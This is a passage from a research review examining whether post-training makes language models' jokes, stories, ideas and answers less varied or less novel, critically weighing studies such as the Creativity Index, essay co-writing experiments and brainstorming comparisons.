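Jokes show the most extreme repetition. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times and got 1,008 jokes, of which 917 were versions of the same 25. The experiment had no base model for comparison, so some of this repetition may reflect how often the same jokes appear on the web. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) printed ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model after ordinary SFT. They contained only five different jokes,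 with four answers about a chicken at a séance and three about atoms making everything up. The paper also printed four answers from a version trained with a different loss function, and each was a different joke. These are only a few examples, but the model trained with ordinary SFT repeated jokes without any preference tuning.

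## Overlap with existing text before and after tuning

The judges in West and Potts's poetry contests could tell whether a poem stood out from 14 others, but not whether its lines already existed on the web. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this overlap with a Creativity Index, which estimates how little of a text someone could piece together from passages in a large collection of web pages. The index was 30.1% lower on average for tuned models than for base models, which means the tuned models' text overlapped more with the web pages. Two later studies compared outputs with the models' own training data and instead found less overlap after tuning.

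### How the index works

The collection is RedPajama, which contains 900 million English web documents. The program DJ Search looks for every run of at least five words that a text shares with this collection. It starts with the first five words and adds the next word as long as the run still has a match. When the match fails, the program drops the first word and continues. A run can't match if part of it doesn't, so the program can skip most of the possible runs.

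For each length L, Lu and colleagues then calculate the share of words that lie outside every matching run of L or more words. They call this share U(L) and add it up over eight lengths:

Creativity Index = U(5) + U(6) + … + U(12).

They chose this range because U is close to 0 for most texts at lengths up to five and close to 1 at lengths of twelve or more. The highest possible score is 8.

Take the sentence "In the middle of the night the goat started singing." Suppose the first seven words appear together on the web, but no run of five or more words that includes "goat" appears there. That leaves three of the ten words outside any match, so U is 0.3 at lengths of 5, 6 and 7. At lengths of 8 to 12, no match is long enough, so U is 1. The index is the sum of these values, 3 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 = 5.9.

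A second version of the index also counts near matches. If a run has no exact match, the program compares it with runs in the most similar documents. It uses word embeddings to pair each content word with the most similar word in the other run, regardless of word order, and averages the similarities. The paper gives the threshold for a match as a distance of 0.95, but almost any two runs would be that close, so the threshold is presumably a similarity of 0.95. If some web page contained "night the goat began singing", the last five words of the example would have a near match, and U(5) would fall to 0.

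| Minimum length of match | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 to 12 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 each | 5.9 |
| Exact and near matches | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 each | 5.6 |

### Novels, poems and speeches

Lu and colleagues took 100 extracts from recent novels, 100 popular modern poems and 100 famous speeches. Five tuned models received the opening sentence or line of each and wrote up to 288 tokens. The models were GPT-3 (a version tuned to follow instructions), ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 and OLMo Instruct.

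The before-and-after comparison covered only novels. It paired base versions of GPT, Llama 2 and OLMo with their tuned counterparts.

| Difference in Creativity Index | Exact matches | Exact and near matches |
|---|---|---|
| Human novels against tuned models | +52.2% | +102.5% |
| Human poems against tuned models | +31.1% | not reported |
| Human speeches against tuned models | +115.3% | not reported |
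| Novels after tuning against before | −30.1% | −8.9% |

A drop of 30.1% is large by the standards of human writing. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, which means *Twilight* scored about 26% lower.

The share of the gap between machine and human writing that tuning explains depends heavily on whether the index includes near matches. On a scale where tuned models score 100, human novelists score about 152 and base models about 143 for exact matches alone, so tuning would account for most of the gap. With near matches included, human novelists score about 203 and base models only about 110, so tuning would account for roughly a tenth of the gap. These estimates are rough because the human comparison used five tuned models and the before-and-after comparison used three pairs. But they suggest that base models already wrote text close to what was on the web, and that tuning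 mainly brought the wording closer.

The human comparison may also be a little unfair for poems and speeches. Lu and colleagues removed copies and quotations of each human text from the collection before scoring that text, because otherwise a famous speech would score zero. A model that recited the rest of the speech from its first sentence would presumably still have been scored against those copies. The novels don't have this problem because they came out after RedPajama's cutoff date.

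Lu and colleagues attribute the before-and-after difference to RLHF, but their experiment tests post-training as a whole because it included no intermediate checkpoints. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, describe the post-training of OLMo 7B Instruct as SFT followed by DPO. The GPT models also aren't a matched pair, because Lu and colleagues used davinci-002 as the base version, while the tuned GPT-3 and ChatGPT both descend from a different base model, code-davinci-002, according to OpenAI's model index for researchers.

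### Stock phrases or copying?

A low score doesn't mean that a model copied from anyone. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a matching fragment may appear in many documents, so a match doesn't prove that the model memorized a particular one. In their main example, ChatGPT wrote an abstract for a paper about poetry and AI. Its phrase "Through a critical analysis of the relationship between" matched an article about family migration, and a phrase about integrating AI matched a passage about a mobile phone. These phrases are academic and commercial clichés, and using them isn't plagiarism.

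Some independent evidence suggests that tuning favours such phrases. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared how well base and tuned models predict words in different contexts. Llama 2 7B Chat was worse than its base model overall, but better in 17 of the 26 types of context where the two differed noticeably. In both the Llama and OLMo families, the tuned models were better at predicting conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions, such as "have a word with" someone. If tuning made these phrases more likely, models would both predict them better and write them more often, but better prediction alone doesn't show that they write them more often.

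Models may still copy some text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that nearly all the text in a few responses to ordinary requests matched existing web pages, often in snippets from several sources.

Lu and colleagues also counted how many documents it takes to cover half the words in a text. The average was 13.4 for machine-written novels and 41.2 for human ones. Models may borrow from fewer sources, but stock phrases would also lower the count, because one long formulaic document can contain many of them.

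### Machine-written pages in the collection

Some of the web pages may themselves be machine-written. Two of the passages that Lu and colleagues print as matches for ChatGPT's abstract read like chatbot prose. One discusses using "chat GPT-3" in recruitment, and the other introduces an "AI language model".

If AI assistants wrote part of the collection, a tuned model could score low because its phrases match theirs, even if those phrases are rare in human writing. This would lower tuned models' scores more than base models' and exaggerate the effect of tuning. The bias was probably small for fiction in a collection this old, but it would be larger in a newer one.

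GPT-4's training data were more recent than RedPajama, so Lu and colleagues had three open models continue 150,000 web sentences and searched the machine-written results instead. Human novels scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4's novels resembled other models' writing more than human novels did, but it is only weak evidence of how much of GPT-4's text already existed on the web.

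### Nonsense is also new

The most serious problem with the before-and-after comparison is that incoherent text overlaps little with existing text. Lu and colleagues don't report filtering the outputs for quality or using a separate prompt for the base models, which may have received an instruction to write part of a novel and responded with something else. Some of the 30.1% difference could therefore come from the tuned models making fewer errors. Counting near matches doesn't settle this, because garbled text can contain the same content words as a web page in a different order.

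Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested how well unusual word sequences correspond to creative writing. Twenty-six professional writers judged individual expressions in passages by people and by OLMo models. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense by itself and fitted its context. The writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be not creative about 91% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because they rated only 7% of all the expressions as novel. The odds that an expression was creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty.

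Saakyan and colleagues found that the more unusual an OLMo expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context. They found no such relationship in the human passages. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of originality for these models than for a human author, and a base model that scores higher than its tuned version isn't necessarily more inventive.

### Two studies with the opposite result

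Padmakumar and colleagues compared OLMo 7B with its tuned version on 250 prompts for each of three tasks. The models completed children's stories, wrote single lines of poetry and solved practical problems with everyday objects. The researchers searched OLMo's training data, including its post-training data, rather than the web, and measured the share of n-grams in the outputs that did not appear there. GPT-4o rated the quality of each output, and the table gives these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

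| | Unseen 5-grams, base → tuned | Quality, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Story completion | 37.4% → 42.2% | 0.77 → 0.85 |
| Lines of poetry | 41.3% → 70.5% | 0.39 → 0.62 |
| Practical problems | 52.0% → 55.9% | 0.46 → 0.62 |

Incoherence can't easily explain this result, since the tuned model produced more new n-grams while also writing better.

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because one searched the web and the other searched the training data. This may be right, but a larger collection produces more matches for both models, so size alone wouldn't change which model has more. The tuned model's phrases would have to be especially common in pages that are in RedPajama but not in OLMo's training data. Scoring the same outputs against both collections would test this.

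The prompts may matter as much. Padmakumar and colleagues gave the base model five examples of each task, so it had human text to imitate. In the poetry task, only 35.8% of the 5-grams in the human lines were absent from OLMo's training data, about half the tuned model's figure, probably because many of the lines came from published poems. A base model given five such lines may well reproduce another line from its training data. The examples would then partly explain the large increase after tuning. The increases on the other two tasks are much smaller. A children's story or a single line of verse is also quite different from several paragraphs of a novel.

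The first version of the paper tested only one matched pair. The revised version, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds OLMo 2 and still reports that post-training improves novelty. But its novelty score combines unseen n-grams with quality, and the revision attributes the improvement to quality. So the evidence that tuning reduces overlap with the training data is weaker than the first version suggested.

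Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched for similar meanings instead of shared word sequences. They tested two generations of SmolLM, a family of small open models, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For each output, they retrieved the 100 most similar passages from the training data, took the highest similarity score and divided it by the typical score for human text. Tuned models generally scored lower than base models, meaning their answers were less like the training data. The difference was clearest in SmolLM2.

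This comparison covered maths problems, factual questions and rewriting, so it may not apply to fiction. To avoid counting errors as novelty, Davydov and colleagues included only correct answers, or rewrites close enough to a reference. This left different sets of outputs for the base and tuned models. For example, the maths comparison included 394 answers from the larger SmolLM2 base model and 649 from its tuned version.

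The filter also let through at least one doubtful answer. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model said it isn't harmful and scored 4.88 for similarity. The tuned model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. This warning comes close to contradicting the reference answer, that gum passes through the body, so the low score may reflect bad advice more than originality.

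### Why novelty and variety can move separately

The Creativity Index scores each text separately against a fixed collection of existing text, so it doesn't measure how often a model repeats itself from one text to the next. NoveltyBench compares a model's answers only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much they overlap with existing text.

The lighthouse stories show how tuning could raise novelty while lowering variety. "Elara" is very rare in the web fiction that Hamilton and Mimno searched, so most five-word runs containing the name are probably absent from the web. If a model started calling every heroine Elara, its stories would overlap less with web text and more with each other. If those stories then spread across the web, their index would be lower when calculated against a newer collection, although the stories would be no more or less alike.

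Novelty and variety can also fall together. If raters favour typical text, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose, preference tuning will make models use common phrases more often, so a model's answers will tend to share those phrases with the web and with each other. Lu and colleagues similarly speculate that tuning reduced the variety of the models' wording. Davydov and colleagues instead conclude from their own results that tuning teaches models to answer "in more diverse ways". Overlap with existing text isn't enough to establish either claim. Padmakumar and colleagues collected only one output per prompt, so their data can't show how much answers to the same prompt vary either.

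*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) measures originality of phrasing with the Creativity Index and variety separately, with distinct n-grams and embeddings. Applying both kinds of measure to several continuations from each OLMo 3 checkpoint would show whether originality and variety change at the same stage of training.

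## Brainstormed ideas and co-written essays

If an assistant repeats the same phrases and plots, people who write with its help may sound alike. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this by varying the model people wrote with. They hired 38 freelance writers from the United States to write argumentative essays of about 300 words. The ten topics came from a *New York Times* series for students and included whether college athletes should be paid.

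In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. The order was random. Each condition had 100 essays, ten on each topic.

When a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five continuations of up to 30 tokens. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They used the two models about equally. With each, they asked nine or ten times per essay and accepted a suggestion roughly 70% of the time.

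GPT-3.5 Turbo then summarized each essay as a list of about seven key points. Padmakumar and He scored the similarity of two lists by the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, and averaged the scores over essays on the same topic. They also counted distinct five-word runs and distinct key points, treating points as the same if their wording was similar enough.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
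|---|---|---|---|
| Text supplied by the model | none | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct five-word runs | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points (one of four thresholds) | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions | none | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without a model. The GPT-3 essays were not significantly more alike than those written without a model, although GPT-3 supplied slightly more of the text than InstructGPT did.

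This design avoids two common problems with base models. GPT-3 only had to continue a text, and writers screened its suggestions before any reached an essay. Writers accepted GPT-3's suggestions as often as InstructGPT's, so nonsense is unlikely to explain why the GPT-3 essays were more varied.

The effect is small and uneven, though. When Padmakumar and He compared the two models topic by topic, the similarity of key points differed significantly on five topics by word overlap and on four by an embedding measure. Only the essays about dating differed on both. Uneven results are to be expected with ten essays per topic. The pooled result is probably also less certain than its significance test implies, because the test treats the 100 essays in each condition as independent, when the same 38 people wrote them all and each pair of essays counts towards two scores.

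This version of InstructGPT descends from code-davinci-002, not from the GPT-3 model used here, so some of the difference in results may also come from pretraining. The tuned GPT models that Lu and colleagues tested descend from code-davinci-002 too.

### Text from the model and text from the writer

The editing software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could tell whether the person or the model had written each part of an essay. Five-word sequences that people typed themselves recurred about equally often in all three conditions, while those supplied by InstructGPT recurred more often. Padmakumar and He credited each key point to the person or model that had written most of the sentence that best matched it. People's own points were about as similar to one another with InstructGPT as with GPT-3, but InstructGPT's points were more alike than GPT-3's.

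The added similarity therefore came from the tuned model's text, not from people changing how they wrote. A few short sessions can't show whether someone who uses an assistant for years picks up its habits.

Some of the repetition only restates the question. The most frequent five-word runs in the InstructGPT essays include "selfish to pursue risky sports" and "students should learn in school", which each occur 11 times and come from the essay titles. A model that keeps to the topic would produce such phrases even if it argued something different each time. The drop in distinct key points suggests that the arguments converged as well. Padmakumar and He also found this drop when they grouped the points with an embedding measure.

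### Customers for a coffee machine

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared a matched pair, Llama 2 7B and its chat version, at a temperature of 1. Each model invented 100 customers and wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

The base model's customers covered all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and a wide range of nationalities. The chat version's customers covered six types and three nationalities, and nearly all were women aged 28 to 35. Its reviews were almost all enthusiastic, while the base model's ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A clustering algorithm sorted the sentences in the base model's reviews into 14 groups and the sentences in the chat version's reviews into six. The chat version's reviews were four times as long, which should have given it more room for variety.

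Not all of the base model's variety is useful. Some of the customers it generated were under ten years old, which is implausible for coffee machine reviewers. Mohammadi did not filter the outputs for quality, so the figures overstate how many usable customers the base model produced. But errors can't explain why the chat version generated almost only women around 30.

In a second experiment, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat version. Both models received only those words, so the chat format can't be the cause of the difference. But the score measures shared vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words, and the task is to recall facts about a real computer scientist. A model that recalled the same correct facts every time would score as less varied, which isn't clearly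 a fault.

In the third experiment, Mohammadi had the models continue a sentence about Steve, the head of a startup, and calculated the entropy of the five most likely next tokens at each step. The entropy averaged 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 bits for the chat version. If the five probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, these averages are equivalent to about 2.8 and 1.9 equally likely tokens.

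Mohammadi attributes this to RLHF and gives a toy example of how it could happen. A model repeatedly chooses between two names for a chatbot, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.4. After each choice, the chosen name's log-odds change by its reward minus the reward of the previously chosen name. Switching to the better name raises that name's log-odds by 0.6, and switching back lowers the worse name's log-odds by 0.6. Both changes favour the better name, so its probability moves towards 1, however small the difference in reward. Mohammadi acknowledges that real RLHF has safeguards against this, including the KL penalty. Llama 2's chat version also went through SFT, so the experiments show an effect of post-training as a whole.

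Recent brainstorming studies rarely test a base model. Most compare assistants with people, or compare ways of prompting assistants. For instance, *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) prompted GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for slogans and new uses of everyday objects. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compared the uses that people and GPT-5-mini suggested for a brick and a knife. None of these assistants has a public base version.

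### One product idea and a pool of ideas

An assistant can produce ideas that are good individually but narrow as a set. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured both quality and variety. Their human ideas came from 50 business students in a 2021 product design course, before AI help was common. The task was to invent a product for college students that would sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of the students' ideas at random and had GPT-4 generate 200 more, half of them after it was shown six good ideas from earlier courses. About 20 college-age people rated each idea for purchase intent, and another panel rated novelty.

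| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 with the highest intent | 5 of 200 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity within the pool | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

GPT-4's individual ideas were slightly less novel than the students', by about 4 percentage points, or roughly a third of the standard deviation among ideas. The two pools differed far more in variety, with GPT-4's ideas nearly twice as similar to each other as the students' ideas were. Wording explains little of this gap, because 80 to 90% of it remained after a language model rephrased all 400 ideas.

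The less a student's idea resembled the closest GPT-4 idea, the lower its purchase intent tended to be. Some of the ideas GPT-4 did not propose were therefore unusual because few people would want them.

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested other assistants. The students' ideas had a mean pairwise distance of 0.773, compared with 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.585 for GPT-4 and 0.495 for o3-mini, which repeatedly proposed desk organizers. They state that no single model came close to human diversity, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4 Turbo's score. All of these models are tuned, so any loss of variety from tuning differs between assistants.

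A company can also ask for more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues tested how much that helps by measuring the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest idea in a growing pool from GPT-4o. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. The distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

They describe this as almost human-level coverage, but they don't report the equivalent distance among human ideas. The figures also look less impressive next to the rest of the study. Two random ideas from GPT-4's original pool are on average 0.586 apart, so the closest of 1,000 AI ideas was only moderately closer to a typical student's idea than two unrelated GPT-4 ideas are to each other. Generating ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance to the closest AI idea by about an eighth.

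### Many users or one long list

The variety in a pool of ideas also depends on how the ideas are collected. A hundred ideas can come from one user who asks for a long list or from a hundred users who each ask for one. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) separates these cases. The study collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people, excluding 22 others who spent more than a tenth of the task on other screens. It then ran 99 sessions with GPT-4o, which also gave ten ideas one at a time and could see its earlier ones.

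For their main results, they had a language model sort each idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which gave 28 categories and 810 possible combinations. They avoided embeddings for these results because people phrase the same idea in different ways, while a model describes different ideas in the same way. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, but two model-generated ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71.

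The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89. Embedding measures ranked the conditions in the same order, but the standardized gap was two to three times as large. Embedding measures may also exaggerate the near doubling of similarity among GPT-4's product ideas, although the rephrasing test limits by how much.

Nearly all of the gap arose between sessions. Within a list of ten, each further idea added about 1.02 new categories for both people and GPT-4o, so a single user would have got about as much variety from GPT-4o as from one other person. But GPT-4o's first ideas were similar from one session to the next. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol. The lowest possible score is 3, when all ten first ideas fall into the same three categories.

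This seems to contradict Terwiesch and colleagues, who concluded that newer models tend to give more varied ideas, but the two studies measured different things. Terwiesch and colleagues mostly asked for batches of 100 ideas, so the model could avoid repeating what it had already written. When they had GPT-4o generate a single idea in each session, the mean distance within the pool fell from 0.679 to 0.452. A newer model may well vary its ideas more within a list but give less varied first answers. Deng and colleagues made GPT-4o's pool broader than the human one by changing the prompts, so the model can produce more varied ideas than it does by default.

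### Everyday objects, unrelated words and advertising

Psychologists' standard tests for this kind of thinking include the Alternative Uses Task, in which the test-taker lists unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick, and the Divergent Association Task, in which they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave both tests to 14 tuned models in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*

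On the alternative uses task, every model scored above the average person for originality, with means between the 66th and 78th percentiles. But only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human scores. The models' scores varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 10 percentile points compared with about 29, because human percentiles are by definition spread evenly from 0 to 100.

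GPT-4 had supplied 35 of the 40 best product ideas, but assistants almost never reach the top tenth here, probably because the studies measure different things. A product scores well on purchase intent if many people would want it, while a use scores well on originality if few people would think of it. Similarly, in West and Potts's poetry contests, the tuned models won for pleasantness and the base model for originality.

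Neither test that Haase and colleagues used measures how varied a pool of responses is. The word test scores how far apart in meaning the ten words in a single list are, so a model that gave the same ten unrelated words every time would do very well. They ran the test 100 times on each model and found that most models' scores varied a great deal, from below the human average to far above it. Each score reflects the quality of one list, so this variation doesn't show how often the same words came back.

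Other studies compared pools of human and model ideas directly. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed earlier data and found an average similarity of 0.172 among 774 alternative uses from Dutch students and 0.190 among 781 from GPT-3. In a task about the consequences of unlikely events, the average similarity was 0.112 for people and 0.27 for GPT-4. Because the tasks and the people also differed, GPT-3's smaller gap can't be confidently attributed to lighter tuning.

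Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, turned such comparisons into a single ratio:

ρ = (1 − average similarity of the model's ideas) / (1 − average similarity of people's ideas).

A value of 1 means that the model repeats itself no more than people repeat each other. GPT-4's product ideas would score 0.586/0.779, or about 0.75. Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, smartphone slogans and alternative uses, and all three scored below 1 on every task. For the alternative uses, the shortfall remained when they counted how often two answers contained the same underlying use, so phrasing alone doesn't explain it.

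*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared the quality and variety of 16 models' responses to advertising prompts. To measure quality, 678 marketing professionals chose between anonymous pairs of responses for 100 brands. The models were close, and the best would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. To measure variety, each model answered every prompt ten times, and Bhat and colleagues calculated the average embedding distance between its answers. Llama 3.1 405B was among the three best models for campaign ideas but also among the most repetitive. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the bottom for campaign ideas, though it was one of the two most varied models. The study has no human baseline for variety, so it can't show whether the most varied model matched a group of copywriters.

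### How much of the gap comes from tuning

Deng and colleagues argue that assistants are narrower than groups of people partly because their base models were already narrower. They say that each person knows only a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, that pretraining merges these parts into one distribution, and that post-training narrows it further.

The merging alone would not reduce variety. If one person in a hundred would propose a fitness product for birdwatchers, a model that had learned the distribution of people's ideas perfectly would propose one in about one session in a hundred, and its sessions would be as varied as the people. Skobelev and colleagues make the same point with their bound. The loss must come from learning the distribution imperfectly, from training text that doesn't represent the people in the study, or from something that later makes the model favour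 the most common ideas. Tuning is an obvious candidate for the last. Deng and colleagues suggest that recent post-training explains GPT-5.6-sol's narrower first ideas, but this is a conjecture because they tested no base model.

Mohammadi held the pretraining fixed but had no human answers for comparison. The essay experiment had people write alone, with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT, so its results allow a rough division of the gap between writing alone and writing with InstructGPT. The similarity of key points rose by 0.0124 across that gap, and about two thirds of the increase lies between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. For the share of distinct key points, the same calculation gives 41 to 78%, depending on how similar two points must be to count as one. All these estimates assume that GPT-3 is a fair substitute for InstructGPT's own base model.

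## Repeated answers to questions that are not creative

People give different answers even to questions that don't ask them to invent anything. For example, they choose many different colours when asked which one goes with the word "obligation". They may have different associations, or they may all be equally unsure and guessing. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) separated these two kinds of variety in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* and tested whether preference tuning reduces the first.

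### Simulated people

In the human data for the colour task, participants picked one of 88 colours for a word and later picked again. If everyone has the same vague associations, one person's two choices should differ as much, on average, as the choices of two different people. If people have different associations, each person's choices should be closer together than that. The human choices followed the second pattern. Murthy and colleagues score each word as

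d = (1/S) Σ |ΔE_internal(s) − ΔE_population(s)| / √2,

where S is the number of people and ΔE is the perceived difference between two colours. The internal term compares person s's two choices, and the population term compares choices by different people. Averaged over words, the human score is 15.82.

The formula as printed can give a score well above zero even when people differ only by chance. Suppose everyone picks black or white at random, and the two colours are 100 units apart. The average distance between two choices is then 50, whether they come from the same person or from different people. But each person's own two choices are either 0 or 100 apart, which is always 50 away from the population average, so the score is about 35. The paper's plots avoid this problem by comparing the two averages for each word. They show that human choices vary less within a person than between people,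 while the models' choices vary about equally within and between simulated people.

The second task consists of questions about ten animals and ten US politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering model groups people who make similar judgements about a word, and estimates the probability that the population has more than one concept of it. Among people, this probability averages 0.43 across the animals and 0.69 across the politicians.

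Murthy and colleagues simulated individuals by putting a different introduction before the question for each one. They used 150 introductions for the colour task and 1,800 for the similarity task. Some introductions described a persona, with a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Others were unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, either intact or with the words shuffled. Separate runs used no introduction and a temperature of up to 2.

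Only the introductions could have created a population of simulated people with real differences. Without them, all answers at a given temperature come from the same probabilities, so raising the temperature can't produce individuals who think differently. The unrelated and shuffled sentences increased the scores more than the personas did, but they also led to more invalid answers.

### What preference tuning changed

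The study compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Most pairs consisted of an instruction-tuned model and a preference-tuned one, so comparing them tests only part of post-training.

| Comparison model and preference-tuned model | Colour task | Similarity task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat and Starling | similar or lower | generally lower |
| Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral | similar or lower | generally lower |
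| Gemma-Instruct and Zephyr-Gemma | similar or lower, except in the temperature runs | no clear drop |
| Tulu and Tulu-DPO | too many invalid answers | generally lower |
| Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat | too many invalid answers | too many invalid answers |

The entries compare the preference-tuned model's diversity with that of the model it was paired with. Llama 2 was the only true base model, so no comparison between a base model and a tuned one remained.

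Preference tuning lowered the colour score by about 0.5 on average. The drop is statistically clear but small compared with the human score of 15.82. No model came close to that score, with or without preference tuning. In the similarity task, preference tuning lowered the probability of multiple concepts by about 0.08. A few models without preference tuning reached the human level in this task, although the paper's abstract says that none did. People disagreed more about politicians than about animals, but the models did not reproduce this difference.

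Several pairs differ in more than preference tuning. OpenChat had already been trained with a form of reinforcement learning. Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral share a base model but were trained on different instruction data. Google also used RLHF to train Gemma-Instruct, which may be why that pair showed no consistent loss of variety. The Tulu pair best isolates the effect of preference tuning, but it produced usable results on only one task.

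Experiments that start from instruction-tuned models also don't measure the variety already lost during SFT. On 100 open-ended queries from the Infinity-Chat collection, Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already very similar after SFT and became only modestly more so after DPO and reinforcement learning. It is therefore not surprising that preference tuning can have a small effect even when there is a large gap in variety between models and people.

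### Three viewpoints in one answer

A reply to an open question can mention several answers, whereas a colour task makes the model choose one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent loss of variety occurs because a tuned model combines in one long answer what its base model would have said over several short ones.

The terms "distributional pluralism" and "Overton pluralism" come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if its answers to a repeated question vary as people's views do. It has Overton pluralism if a single answer presents the range of reasonable views.

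Suppose the question is whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and there are three viewpoints: the air would be cleaner, shops would lose customers, and disabled residents would struggle to get around. A base model gives three short answers with one viewpoint each. One tuned model gives three long answers that each include all three viewpoints, and another gives three long answers that always leave out the one about disabled residents.

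| | Base: A, B, C | Tuned: ABC three times | Tuned: AB three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of different answers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Viewpoints in each answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Viewpoints in the whole set | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Comparing whole answers gives both tuned models the same low score, although only one has lost a viewpoint. A reader learns more from a single answer by either tuned model than from one by the base model.

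Lake and colleagues tested their account with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They used 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open questions from web forums and other sources. Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.5. They also ran the base model with a prompt containing instructions and three example answers. Similarity in the table is the number of distinct word stems two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

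| | Base | Base with examples | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial questions: similarity | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Length (base = 1) | 1 | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| Open questions: similarity | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Helpfulness | 3.08 | 4.34 | 4.94 |
| Length (base = 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Some of the rise in similarity could come from length alone. If two answers each use a random 30% of a topic's vocabulary, their expected overlap is about 0.18, and at 50% it is about 0.33. But length can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were about a quarter as long as the chat version's and even more alike, at 0.45.

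Lake and colleagues tested whether the chat version had dropped anything useful by comparing each of its answers with five from the base model. GPT-4 judged how fully the chat answer covered each base answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. The chat answer covered most of the content in the helpful base answers, and the base answers with content it lacked tended to be unhelpful.

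On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered either yes or no. The chat version presented both sides much more often, and its stance varied less from sample to sample. This is also good evidence for the coverage argument, because the measured variety fell even though the answers still covered both sides.

The test of lost content is less conclusive. The base model's average helpfulness was 2.21, so it had few good answers to lose. If the judge rates an unusual opinion as unhelpful, the test will not count its disappearance as a loss. Five samples will also usually miss a view that the base model expresses once in a hundred answers. A second version of the test used word overlap instead of GPT-4's judgement of coverage, but this would make short base answers look poorly covered whatever they contained. If a long answer has 200 distinct words and includes all 20 from a short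 one, the overlap is only 0.1 even though nothing is missing.

An answer that presents both sides of a yes-or-no question can still leave out many of the views people hold. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models' answers to 60 questions covered the views of a representative US sample of 1,208 people. Eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every viewpoint was represented. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered less of the range of crowd opinion once a user had revealed a belief.

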